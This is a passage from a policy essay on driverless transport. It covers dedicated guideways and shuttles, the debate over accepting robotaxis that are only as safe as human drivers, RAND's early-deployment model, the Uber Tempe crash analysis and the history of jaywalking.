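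Heathrow Airport opened a smaller system in 2011, with 21 pods running between Terminal 5 and a business car park. How It Works' *Top 5 Facts* puts the cost at £30 million for 3.8 km of guideway and the expected traffic at 500,000 passengers a year. The maker, Ultra Global PRT, later reported that the pods were available 99.72% of the time and had carried 1.2 million passengers in 26,066 hours of operation, or about 46 an hour. That is roughly 400,000 a year if the pods ran day and night.

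Jacksonville, Florida, put its autonomous shuttles in ordinary traffic. The service, called NAVI, opened in June 2025 with 14 Ford vans on a downtown street. Each van has an employee aboard to take over if necessary, according to Jacksonville Today's *Autonomous NAVI shuttles could extend to the Beaches* (2026). *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* (Wilson, 2026) gives the price as $65 million for a 3.5-mile route. Sustainable Bus' *Jacksonville's autonomous bus project NAVI completes first year* (2026) reports that NAVI carried just over 15,200 passengers and drove about 61,000 miles autonomously in its first year. That is about one passenger for every four miles. Local journalists alleged that the transit agency paid employees to ride the vans to raise the count, which the agency denied. Because every van had a person ready to take over, the mileage is almost no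 evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

The costs in the table come from different decades and cover different items, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The hourly figures are averages over the whole service day, not peaks.

| System | Separation | Cost per km | Riders per hour | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgantown | own guideway | about $17 million in 1970s money, or roughly $100 million today | about 760 | running |
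| Heathrow pods | own guideway | about £8 million | about 46 | running, by the airport's undated account |
| ParkShuttle | own lane, barriers at crossings | at least €3.8 million | about 80 in 2018 | back in service with new shuttles |
| NAVI | none | about $11.5 million | about 5 | due to pause on 1 January 2027 |

Separation alone doesn't attract riders. Morgantown's campus is spread over three miles of steep hills, and in 2007 its downtown part had a shortage of more than 3,000 parking spaces, so students had good reason to use the automated cars. But according to Nemo (2022), Jacksonville's elevated Skyway, a fully separate driverless line that opened in 1989, never came close to the ridership the city had expected.

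*Cities Should Not Build for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Skorup and Hamilton, describes a 2.3-mile "smart corridor" on Atlanta's North Avenue, which the city equipped to work with its own automated shuttles and used for test rides. Despite its name, it is not a corridor reserved for automated vehicles. Skorup and Hamilton argue that private developers' technology will overtake such equipment before cities finish installing it. This is a better objection to electronics than to a reserved lane, which buses can use if the automated vehicles never come.

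### Aramis

A private track doesn't guarantee success either. Aramis was a French plan for small driverless cabins that would cross Paris on their own guideway. The cabins would form trains, linked only electronically, then separate towards different destinations so that passengers wouldn't have to change. Its backers worked on it from around 1970 and gave up in 1987.

The sociologist Bruno Latour interviewed the people involved for his book *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*, and found no single decision or defect that had killed the project. As Tennant and Stilgoe quote him, the developers "believed in the autonomy of technology" and left a system that was still "weak and fragile" without support. Latour thought that a new machine survives only if its backers keep adapting it to its surroundings and winning allies for it. The backers of Aramis held on to the original idea while budgets,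 politicians and the city's needs changed.

His explanation is hard to test, because every abandoned project lost its supporters at some point. But Aramis can be compared with VAL, a simpler driverless metro with platform doors, also built by Matra, the company that developed Aramis. VAL opened in Lille in 1983 and still runs. Both designs had their own tracks, which made the vehicles' task easier by keeping the public out of the way. VAL's trains only had to follow one another from station to station, but Aramis's cabins had to join and separate while moving, which made their task difficult again.

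### Fewer hazards, fewer places

A corridor is useful mainly to people whose trips start and end near it. If people will walk half a mile to NAVI's 3.5-mile route, it serves about 4.3 square miles, or 0.6% of Jacksonville's 747. Another 3.5 miles would cost a similar amount. By contrast, a participant in the American government's early desert races for driverless vehicles told Tennant and Stilgoe that the attraction of software was that a company could spend billions on one car and then copy it for almost nothing. Pods on guideways have spread slowly. Thomas (2011), in *Will Heathrow project see personal rapid transit take off... at long last?*, counted three such systems in the world, 36 years after Morgantown's had opened.

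The ParkShuttle shows how hard it can be for an automated vehicle to leave its corridor. Its planners wanted to extend the route to a waterfront ferry stop by 2020, which required driving about 300 metres on public roads with no steward aboard. The old shuttles stopped running in 2019, and their replacements entered service after technical setbacks and the pandemic. Roos, in *Autonomous Parkshuttle back in service*, describes the new shuttles as "designed for future use in combination with regular traffic". The extension had apparently still not opened in July 2025, when Euronews' *The Netherlands trials first self-driving bus* (2025) described a different service, to Rotterdam's airport, as the country's first self-driving bus. That bus carried a driver because Dutch rules still required one on public roads, so the law may have delayed the ParkShuttle extension as much as the technology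 did.

A painted bus lane is a cheaper compromise. It removes most of the traffic alongside the vehicle, but cars still turn across it, cyclists may share it and passengers step out at every stop. The software still has to predict other people's movements at each junction.

Corridors also take up street space. A city traffic lane with a green light 40% of the time passes roughly 700 cars an hour, carrying perhaps 900 people. The ParkShuttle's six vehicles can carry about 575 people an hour in each direction at peak times if every place is full. Morgantown's system can carry several times as many people as the traffic lane. So a busy automated line can justify taking a lane from cars, but most of the small shuttle services so far could not.

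Fences make walking harder. If a fenced corridor has a crossing every 400 metres, someone who wants to reach the building directly opposite may have to walk up to 400 metres further, which takes nearly five minutes. The cyclists on the ParkShuttle's overpass probably wanted to avoid a similar detour. Planners can avoid this problem by raising the track, but that is expensive. Jacksonville planned to spend $246 million converting the 2.5-mile Skyway into an elevated road for automated shuttles, or about $61 million per kilometre, even though the structure already exists. By August 2026 the transit agency was re-examining its plans for automated vehicles, according to Jacksonville Today's *JTA* (2026).

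### The same corridor with a driver

Some benefits people credit to automation come from the corridor. CleanTechnica's *Automated Battery Cars Replace Buses at Heathrow Airport* (2011) reports that Heathrow chose automated pods over other options for a 60% improvement in travel time and a 40% saving in operating costs. But a bus on its own guideway would also avoid traffic. A fair test of automation would compare the pods with that bus, and the most obvious difference would be the driver's pay.

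If a driver costs €40 an hour, a 7.5-minute one-way trip costs €5 in driver time, which is 50 cents each for ten passengers or 5 cents each for a hundred. Automation therefore saves the most per passenger on small or half-empty vehicles, for which a dedicated lane is hardest to justify. A full tram carries enough people to justify the lane, but automating it would save little per passenger.

The ParkShuttle's timetable has six shuttles running at peak times and three the rest of the time. The maximum wait at peak times is 2.5 minutes, which implies a round trip of about 15 minutes. If the peaks last four hours of the 15-hour day, putting a driver in every shuttle would take 57 hours of work a day, while staffing the control room with one operator takes 15. But three ordinary buses with room for 60 people each could handle the peak, and one could cover the rest of the day, for 23 hours of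 drivers' work. Compared with those buses, automation saves only eight hours of work a day, and that saving has to cover the control system and its upkeep. Boersma and colleagues found that staff were still the ParkShuttle's largest running cost.

Passengers could wait 15 minutes for a single bus outside the peak, but at most six for a shuttle. A driverless system makes it affordable to run many small vehicles, so its main advantage over a bus is frequency. The Morgantown system takes this furthest, with 20-passenger cars that would make about 335 trips an hour at full capacity. No university would hire drivers for that many trips. The whole system runs with a little over 30 managers, controllers and maintenance workers.

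NAVI had neither advantage, because it paid for both the software and an attendant in every van. In September 2026 the transit agency, facing a $39 million budget shortfall, announced that it would pause the service. According to a local television report quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026), the agency's interim head said the vans would go back to manual driving because the software licence was running out. The agency expected the change to save about $487,000 a month, though it is unclear how much of that was the software. At the first year's average of some 1,270 riders a month, the saving comes to more than $380 per ride.

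## The case for leaving roads alone and accepting failures like a human driver's

Around 2018, while Atlanta had its smart corridor, Waymo was taking its first paying passengers around Phoenix on streets with no special equipment. Skorup and Hamilton took that contrast as a sign that cars would outgrow public "smart streets" before cities finished building them. The main sensor on Google's original self-driving car cost $75,000. A few years later, sensors cost 90% less, and manufacturers were aiming for under $500.

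Skorup and Hamilton also object to who would pay. They argue that in the twentieth century drivers' taxes subsidised railways that many drivers never used, and that people without cars still pay for part of the roads. They would rather charge users by the mile, which they expect to be politically easier once the charge is part of the price of a ride.

They were right about the main point, since robotaxis now work on ordinary streets in 14 American cities. But General Motors, their other example of a company pressing ahead, closed its driverless subsidiary, Cruise, in December 2024. Cheaper sensors also still can't see through a parked van. Their argument is therefore much stronger against roadside equipment that duplicates what is on the car than against equipment that covers the car's blind spots.

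If roads stay roughly as they are, the choice is between human drivers and driverless cars on the same streets. Human drivers kill many people, and those deaths continue while society waits for a nearly perfect car. On this view, society should therefore judge driverless cars against human drivers rather than against perfection.

### One standard for people, another for machines

*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, made this case at length in July 2026. It starts with the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when some Waymos stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out because their requests for confirmation came faster than remote staff could answer. Waymo later reported that its cars had got through more than 7,000 such junctions, and nobody was hurt, but videos of the stopped cars still spread. Slotkin writes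 that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that those deaths did not make the news.

His figure is a little high for 2025. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites the federal government's early estimate of 36,640 deaths that year, or about 100 a day. The lower number doesn't weaken the contrast.

Slotkin thinks people compare self-driving cars with an idealised version of their own driving, and that this double standard leads to deaths by slowing adoption. He cites Waymo's figure that, over more than 220 million miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the same roads.

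Slotkin doesn't think better statistics will be enough to earn people's trust. A doctor who studies patients' experience told him that patients lose trust in a hospital when they see a used bandage on the floor, even if they know it can't hurt them. Slotkin felt something similar in January 2026, when his Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there through a green light. He had argued for the cars in the *New York Times* a month earlier, and he began to wonder whether he had been too certain. He wants companies to measure how safe people feel and publish the results, as American hospitals have to do with patients' experience.

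Slotkin also wants the government to make every operator report how many miles its cars drive and where. The current federal order requires operators to report crashes but not miles, and without mileage nobody can compare a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. A doctors' letter in May 2026 also asked for stronger reporting and urged states to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers", according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). Axios adds that Slotkin co-founded a healthcare venture firm and that some readers criticised his newspaper essay as pro-Waymo.

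One of Slotkin's examples weakens the case for leaving roads alone. Oslo and Helsinki had no pedestrian or cyclist deaths in 2019, and he praises their officials for defending unpopular changes to streets and speed limits until the results came in. Helsinki's changes took decades, while Oslo began its aggressive overhaul only in 2015. Neither city was adapting its roads for driverless cars, but Oslo's record makes it harder to claim that streets change too slowly to matter.

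Slotkin's newspaper essay compared robotaxis to a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, contrasts this with the opposite argument from a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*, whose co-author thinks regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as self-driving tests have caused. That argument misunderstands trials, because patients die even in successful cancer trials, and monitors check whether more die with the drug than without it.

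Slotkin's comparison with a drug trial is also imperfect. Pedestrians haven't consented, as patients in a trial do. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, whereas a trial assigns the drug at random. Waymo also keeps changing its cars' software, while the drug stays the same throughout a trial.

### If a robotaxi kills someone

At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, whether society would accept a death "potentially caused by a robot" if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. She answered, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that people inside the company talk about when such a death will happen, not whether, and plan for it.

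She had sounded more cautious in 2021. InsideEVs' *New Waymo Co-CEOs Fear Tesla May Harm Or Slow Autonomous Tech* reports her warning that the industry would get no second chance to introduce the technology if people lost faith in it. The two statements are consistent if years of safe driving build enough trust to survive a death.

Nobody has tested her prediction yet. Slotkin counts two deaths in crashes involving driverless Waymos and says the Waymo was at fault in neither. In one, a driver going about 98 mph through downtown San Francisco set off a seven-car pile-up. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. Another man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). People may forgive a Waymo that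 happened to be at the scene of a crash and still be furious at one that runs a red light.

The public can also judge self-driving cars harshly over much less. After a Waymo and a motorbike collided in London in June 2026, many people online treated a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that the cars were dangerous (O'Malley, 2026).

Like Slotkin, Mawakana asks people to accept a fleet that she believes drives far better than they do, and neither gives a reason to accept one that is only as good. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026 (The Stanford Daily, *Waymo co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana outlines vision for a world of autonomous vehicles*, 2026), an interviewer asked her what "safe enough" meant. She replied, "I think safe enough isn't good enough" (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She said Waymo had reduced serious-injury crashes 13-fold, and that the question was now whether saving lives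 is urgent.

### The Enemy of Good

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to estimate how many lives might be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It examines 500 possible futures, two of which are described in detail in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

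| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than people | nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than people | by 2035 | at launch |
| 80% of American miles automated | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale. This is because Kalra and Groves assumed that the software would improve mainly through experience on the road, so a delay in driving would also delay the improvement. The late cars spread faster once they arrive, but not fast enough to make up for the delay.

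*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that calculates how many people would die each year with driverless cars and without them. The user has to supply all the assumptions: how much driving will grow, how safe ordinary cars will be, how driverless cars will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at launch and later, and whether cars already sold can be upgraded.

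According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early launch saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions studied, and in the short term under nearly all of them. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver starts saving lives as soon as it takes over the driving. Waiting can help only if the early cars cause a lot of extra driving, stay on the road without improving, or turn the public against the technology.

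Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her spouse was then co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

#### What has happened since

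Neither scenario came true. Waymo removed human drivers from its cars in October 2020, but it ran the cars as taxis and did not sell them. The national death rate Defant cites, 1.19 per 100 million miles, implies that Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Waymo's latest safety figures cover, in total, a distance equal to about 0.007% of that.

Yet if those figures are right, Waymo has already reached roughly the level of safety projected for 2035 in RAND's early scenario. The comparison is loose, because Waymo's figure covers serious injuries, mostly on city streets, and RAND's covers deaths everywhere. Still, it suggests that a company can learn a lot from a small fleet. This supports putting some cars on the road early, but it weakens the case for selling them to everyone when they are only 10% safer than people, because companies don't seem to need that many cars to learn.

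There was also a backlash, but it was smaller than Kalra feared. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended Cruise's permits and General Motors eventually wound the company down, but Waymo kept expanding. The Wuhan stoppage killed no one, but China still froze new permits for months.

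A 10% rule would also be almost impossible to enforce, because a regulator can't require proof of such a small advantage before the cars go on sale. A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. If a fleet's true death rate were 10% below the human rate, a standard statistical test would need roughly 29 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance, about 130 times the driving behind Waymo's figures.

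### What a given failure rate saves

The number of lives a fleet saves depends on how much of the driving it takes over and how often it kills people:

$$L = D \times s \times (1 - r)$$

Here *D* is the number of road deaths a year, *s* is the share of miles the fleet takes over, and *r* is the fleet's death rate as a fraction of the human rate. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, close to the American figure, and a driverless fleet takes over a tenth of the miles. Human drivers would have killed 4,000 people on those miles. A fleet with the same death rate would also kill 4,000 and save no lives. At 90% of the human rate, it would kill 3,600 and save 400 lives. At 20%, it would kill 800 and save 3,200.

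This assumes that every driverless mile replaces a human one. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that it won't, because people will travel more when travelling is more pleasant. He quotes the engineer Phil Koopman, who thinks countries should count car deaths per person and not per mile. If the fleet drives a fraction *g* more miles than it replaces, the formula becomes:

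$$L = D \times s \times (1 - r(1 + g))$$

Robotaxis also drive empty. Zipper reports that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. A robotaxi could therefore drive two miles for each private-car mile it replaces, even if people travel no more than before. In the table, positive numbers are lives saved per year and negative numbers are extra deaths.

| Fleet's death rate compared with people's | No extra miles | A quarter more miles | Twice the miles |
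|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −1,000 | −4,000 |
| 90% | 400 | −500 | −3,200 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 20% | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,400 |

The last column is too pessimistic if the extra miles are driven empty, because an empty car has no passengers who could be killed, though it can still hit a pedestrian. It is also too pessimistic for a robotaxi that replaces an ordinary taxi, since ordinary taxis are also empty for part of the day.

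Even so, extra driving can easily erase a small safety advantage per mile. At 90% of the human rate, about 11% more driving cancels the benefit. At 20%, the fleet would have to drive five times the miles it replaced. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, Slotkin's argument holds even with a lot of extra traffic, but an argument for accepting parity fails on safety grounds if traffic increases at all.

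### Reasons to accept a car that only equals people

Regulators sometimes approve new drugs that work no better than old ones if the new ones are cheaper or easier to take. Similarly, a driverless car that is only as safe as a human driver needs some other advantage.

Self-driving cars that crash as often as the average human driver could still save lives, depending on which drivers they replace. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so these cars are safer than they are but more dangerous than a careful, sober driver. A robotaxi fleet with an average crash rate will save lives if people mostly use it to get home from bars, but it will increase deaths if careful drivers switch first. A city could encourage the safer pattern by making rides cheap and plentiful late at night.

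**Learning through deployment.** After a Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio in April 2026, the company updated the software on its whole fleet. When a human driver makes that mistake, at most a few friends learn from it. If deploying cars that are only as safe as human drivers makes a much safer fleet arrive sooner, the early deployment is worth it even though it saves no lives at the time.

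But by the same reasoning, society should also accept cars that are worse than human drivers. Suppose a fleet with 110% of the human death rate covers a tenth of the miles for two years, which causes 800 extra deaths. If this makes a fleet with 20% of the human rate arrive one year sooner, it saves 3,200 lives, for a net gain of 2,400. Most supporters of early deployment would not go that far, and they have a good reason. The 800 deaths are built into the calculation, while the earlier arrival is a guess, and the people who die get none of the later benefit.

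Waymo's record suggests that a company can start with a small fleet and still learn most of what it would from a large one, while avoiding most of the risk. At parity with human drivers, a fleet driving a thousandth of the nation's miles would be involved in about 40 deaths a year, compared with 4,000 for a fleet driving a tenth. The smaller fleet would still drive 3.3 billion miles a year, about 15 times as many as Waymo's figures cover. Learning is therefore a good reason for a limited release at parity, with public reporting of crashes and miles, but a poor reason for a mass release. Updates can also make the software worse. Zipper notes that after Waymos repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, the engineer Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update could be responsible.

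**Cheaper travel** is still mostly a promise. Zipper writes that Waymo charged more in San Francisco than ride-hailing services with human drivers, and that many residents were willing to pay the higher price. If prices do fall, part of what riders save will come from drivers' lost pay. Slotkin concedes that the fear of losing jobs "isn't a misperception" and that safety data can't address it.

Low prices also encourage extra trips, and at the human death rate, every 84 million extra miles would lead to about one death. People already accept that exchange with ordinary cars, though seldom when someone spells it out. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, retells a thought experiment by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who asked law students whether they would accept a gift that made life more pleasant but killed a thousand young people a year. Nearly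 all refused, and he then asked how the gift differed from the car. Someone who thinks the benefits of cars justify the deaths has no consistent reason to reject a robotaxi with the same death rate as human drivers, but someone who thinks there are already too many cars will see cheap rides as a drawback.

**Mobility for people who cannot drive.** Mawakana describes teenagers who gain no independence when they turn sixteen because epilepsy or poor sight keeps them from driving. Even a car only as safe as a human driver would be a large gain for them. If a typical trip is five miles, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would complete about 17 million trips per death, or about half as many if it drove empty half the time. Society lets sighted people impose that risk on others for trips to the shops, so it would be unfair to forbid blind people from doing the same.

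But a taxi with a human driver offers the same trip at a similar risk, and the driver can help a blind passenger to the door. Waymo had to build a feature that honks the horn so that blind passengers can find the car. The mobility argument therefore depends on robotaxis being cheaper or easier to get than taxis. Where they are, it is the best of these reasons for accepting parity, because the people who benefit most are those who now have the fewest ways to travel.

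### Asking people to be "lawful and considerate"

Under the argument so far, people would only have to tolerate the cars' failures. Andrew Ng, a former Baidu executive and a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, suggested that they should also behave better around the cars. Brooks quotes a 2018 interview from The Verge in which the reporter asked Ng whether self-driving systems could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the person was in a crosswalk, but said bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. Instead of building AI to solve that problem, he wanted to work with the government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate".

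Brooks refused to believe that Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". Developers had promised cars that would work on existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, he wrote, but now that promise depended on everyone else changing their behaviour. If people could be made to change, he argued, governments should save those lives at once without the cars, starting by asking people to obey the law against drunk driving. He added that the people who would have to change were not even the companies' customers.

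The arithmetic supports Brooks. If better behaviour cut deaths by a tenth on all roads, it would save 4,000 lives a year, as many as a flawless driverless fleet would save by driving a tenth of the miles. But his joke about drunk driving also shows why nobody should count on better behaviour, because governments have been asking people for decades not to drive drunk.

Two of Brooks's readers gave better answers than Ng did. One pointed out that no car can "magically teleport away" from someone who jumps out from behind a parked bus, so it is reasonable to expect other road users to take some care of themselves. The other, who had driven for more than 35 years, lived in Las Vegas and had trained himself there to be alert to every pedestrian near the road, a habit that was little use in San Francisco's crowded streets. People already adjust to the traffic around them, and they can adjust to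 driverless cars too.

On this view, Ng's highway example is reasonable, because human drivers also rely on people not to bounce down highways. He was asking for nothing that the law and common sense didn't already require. Brooks himself told his readers that cities and people would have to adapt gradually, over decades. He was annoyed that the people who had announced that self-driving cars were already here were now adding conditions.

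They still disagree about requests that go beyond what human drivers need. A company might want pedestrians to stop hesitating at the kerb because its software misreads hesitation, which would give pedestrians a new duty to accommodate the software. The human-level standard already rules this out. Human drivers share the streets with drunks, children and jaywalkers, and their crash rate includes the resulting collisions, so a fleet that can match that rate only if people become more considerate hasn't met the standard.

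## The case that roads and people both change, and the public should choose how

Ng asked pedestrians to adapt to driverless cars, and Toyota wants equipment at blind junctions. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, expects both roads and people to change, even where companies say neither needs to. He thinks no vehicle is fully autonomous, because every vehicle needs something from its surroundings. Other people have to supply what it needs, so he thinks they should have a say in what they supply and who benefits.

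In the Wilson Center's *Smart Infrastructure for Smart Cars*, an interview from around 2020, Stilgoe draws on two critiques of autonomy, one technical and one political. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, argues that every automated system works only under particular conditions, which somebody has to maintain. The philosopher Langdon Winner argues that people build purposes and values into technologies. If everyone talks about a technology as a force with its own momentum, they stop debating those purposes.

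### Moving the driver somewhere else

According to Tennant and Stilgoe, Mindell thinks automation moves people's work to other places, such as a control booth, and to other times. He calls the idea that machines simply take people's places the "myth of replacement". A programmer who decided last year how a car should respond to cyclists is still partly responsible for how it responds to one today. The American military needs 168 people to keep an "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Even a robot vacuum cleaner needs its owner to tidy the floor first.

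For a century, people have overlooked the humans who control seemingly driverless cars. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015), a thesis that Mindell co-supervised, describes an empty car that lurched down Broadway in August 1925 while a man in the car behind steered it by radio. When a similar car came to Fredericksburg in 1932, a newspaper wrote that it moved "as though there were an invisible driver at the wheel".

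A Waymo is far more automated than that, because its own software steers and remote staff mostly answer questions. London's first self-driving service is less automated than Waymo's. Uber started it on 3 September 2026 with 15 cars that run software from the British company Wayve, and Bangor University reports that each car has a human safety driver inside.

Mindell's argument doesn't settle much on its own, because human drivers also depend on road markings, traffic lights and other people's habits, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. The argument matters when a driverless car needs something that a human driver doesn't, especially when someone who gains nothing from the car has to provide it. Waymo pays for its remote staff, for example, but it doesn't compensate pedestrians who have to wait longer at the kerb.

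Winner's argument is a reason to give that pedestrian a say. Tennant and Stilgoe would rather ask where the cars are appropriate and who is likely to benefit than treat robotaxis as inevitable and discuss only when they will arrive. In the Wilson Center interview, Stilgoe suggests starting with disabled people and with places that have little transport, then working out what vehicles they need and who should own them. Some residents will want other things. Hatlestad (2026) wrote *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* for a San Diego climate group that wants safer streets and better public transport and doesn't think robotaxis will cure dependence on cars.

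The acceptable level of danger is also a choice, and governments tolerate much more risk on roads than in the air. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, attributes the gap between America's road deaths and the almost complete absence of deaths among airline passengers to what leaders have decided is "safe enough". Those decisions explain only part of the gap, since drivers also face hazards that pilots don't, such as children running out from behind parked vans. But no engineer can calculate how much risk governments ought to tolerate. When Tennant and Stilgoe asked one engineer how safe was safe enough, the engineer replied, "I'm throwing the ball over to you."

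### What developers admitted in private

Tennant and Stilgoe call the things a vehicle depends on its "attachments", a term they take from Latour. Their anonymous interviews took place between 2019 and 2021 and lasted about an hour each. Sixteen interviewees worked in research and development at self-driving companies, eleven were academic technologists and six worked for carmakers. Most of the others were researchers or policymakers.

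The interviewees described attachments inside the car, on the road and in the wider world. Inside the car, one worried about a detailed map that no longer matches the street. If a windstorm twists a traffic light out of position, the car may stop dead. On the road, software has to recognise pedestrians and also tell someone about to step off the kerb from someone waiting for a bus. In the wider world, companies need patient investors, helpful laws and a lot of dull human work. One mapping specialist mentioned a team of 100 people in India who labelled lidar data.

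Developers dealt with these attachments in three ways. Some relied on "brute force", collecting more and more data until the software could cope with anything. "Pedestrians don't need to do anything different," one said. Another said a company funded by venture capital couldn't wait for American governments to build infrastructure.

Others planned to "solve the world one place at a time" by mapping an area in detail and keeping the cars inside it. One start-up's chief executive decided to begin with freeways because they are more predictable, but found that investors took this limited start as a sign of a weak engineering team.

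A third group wanted to "reduce the complexity of the space" by changing the surroundings. Some of their ideas, such as separate bike lanes and protected crossings, would make streets safer with or without driverless cars, while others would mainly help the software. One researcher said his job would be much easier if people agreed to cross only at zebra crossings. Another called a ban on jaywalking the "authoritarian version" of this approach and a reminder "of how dumb the machines are".

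Tennant and Stilgoe predict that companies will drift from the second approach towards the third. A company that has mastered easy places has to expand into harder ones, and it will be tempted to make those places resemble its cars' operating domain. Cities that want the service may agree to this and repair or simplify their streets one place at a time.

The interviews are good evidence of what developers worried about but weak evidence of what the cars need. Tennant and Stilgoe didn't test any vehicles, and they interviewed people when many in the industry were disappointed with its progress. The developer who said that pedestrians don't need to do anything different could have been right.

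### The jaywalker Uber's software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any marked crossing. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the crash using 48 public documents, including 18 from federal investigators and 23 press reports. He coded each document for factors that contributed to the crash, then grouped them into broader types.

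The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and each time it lost the record of her earlier movement. It could assign most road users a likely goal to help predict their paths, but its designers had not provided one for jaywalkers. With 1.5 seconds left, it treated her as stationary. At 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency, then waited one second in case this was a false alarm. At 39 mph, a car covers more than 17 metres in that time. The operator, whose job was to step in, had been looking down for about a third of the trip.

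Macrae sorts the causes into five sources of risk.

| Source of risk | What it covers | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | how one part's failure spreads to others | a wrong label meant no predicted path, which meant no early braking |
| Organisational | staffing, supervision and rules | no safety manager, and one operator in each car instead of two |
| Technological | what the equipment can and can't do | Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove |
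| Epistemic | what people know and fail to learn | serious near misses reportedly waited days for review |
| Cultural | what people value and assume | managers reportedly chased mileage, and staff couldn't halt testing |

These sources also reinforce one another. According to press reports, Uber cut the number of operators in each car partly to log more miles, which left nobody to notice when the remaining operator stopped watching the road.

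Macrae calls his framework provisional because it rests on one crash. It also lacks a comparison with other companies, which may have had ambitious targets and weak supervision without killing anyone. Its five categories are so broad that they could cover the causes of almost any accident. They are more useful as a checklist for investigators than for predicting which company will fail next.

The case supports Mindell more than Winner. Most of the failures were inside Uber, and a better-run company could have fixed them without consulting the public or changing the road. The exception is Arizona's light regulation, which elected officials had chosen and advertised. Uber went there partly because of it, after California revoked its licences.

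Uber's operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking. Yet the software was built on the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, which hardly any American would have assumed a century earlier.

### How pedestrians lost the street

In 1910 most Americans, including many motorists, thought that streets were for everyone and that a fast driver was to blame for any harm he caused. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) traces how this changed over the next two decades. The law mostly favored pedestrians. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged "to the city, not to the automobilists", and in 1921 another Illinois judge struck down a rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks or cross at right angles.

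Norton estimates that more than 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before, and that about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Many people wanted to change the car. In Cincinnati, 42,000 residents, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a device that would cut a car's engine at 25 mph. Three years later, police chiefs in a national survey favoured such devices by 318 to 161.

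The Cincinnati petition frightened the car industry and the motor clubs. Charles Hayes, the president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned that bad publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions". He wanted to persuade people that streets were made for vehicles. But fines and painted crosswalks had not kept pedestrians out of the road. In Kansas City, women had hit police officers with their parasols when the officers told them to move.

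Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. In 1915, when New York's police commissioner applied the word to people who crossed mid-block, the *New York Times* called it "truly shocking". Safety campaigns, with the motor clubs' encouragement, then spread the term around the country. In 1920, San Francisco held mock trials of pedestrians in the street. In Grand Rapids a year later, Boy Scouts handed offenders cards explaining that cutting corners had been fine in the days of horses, but "conditions have changed!" At a New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker.

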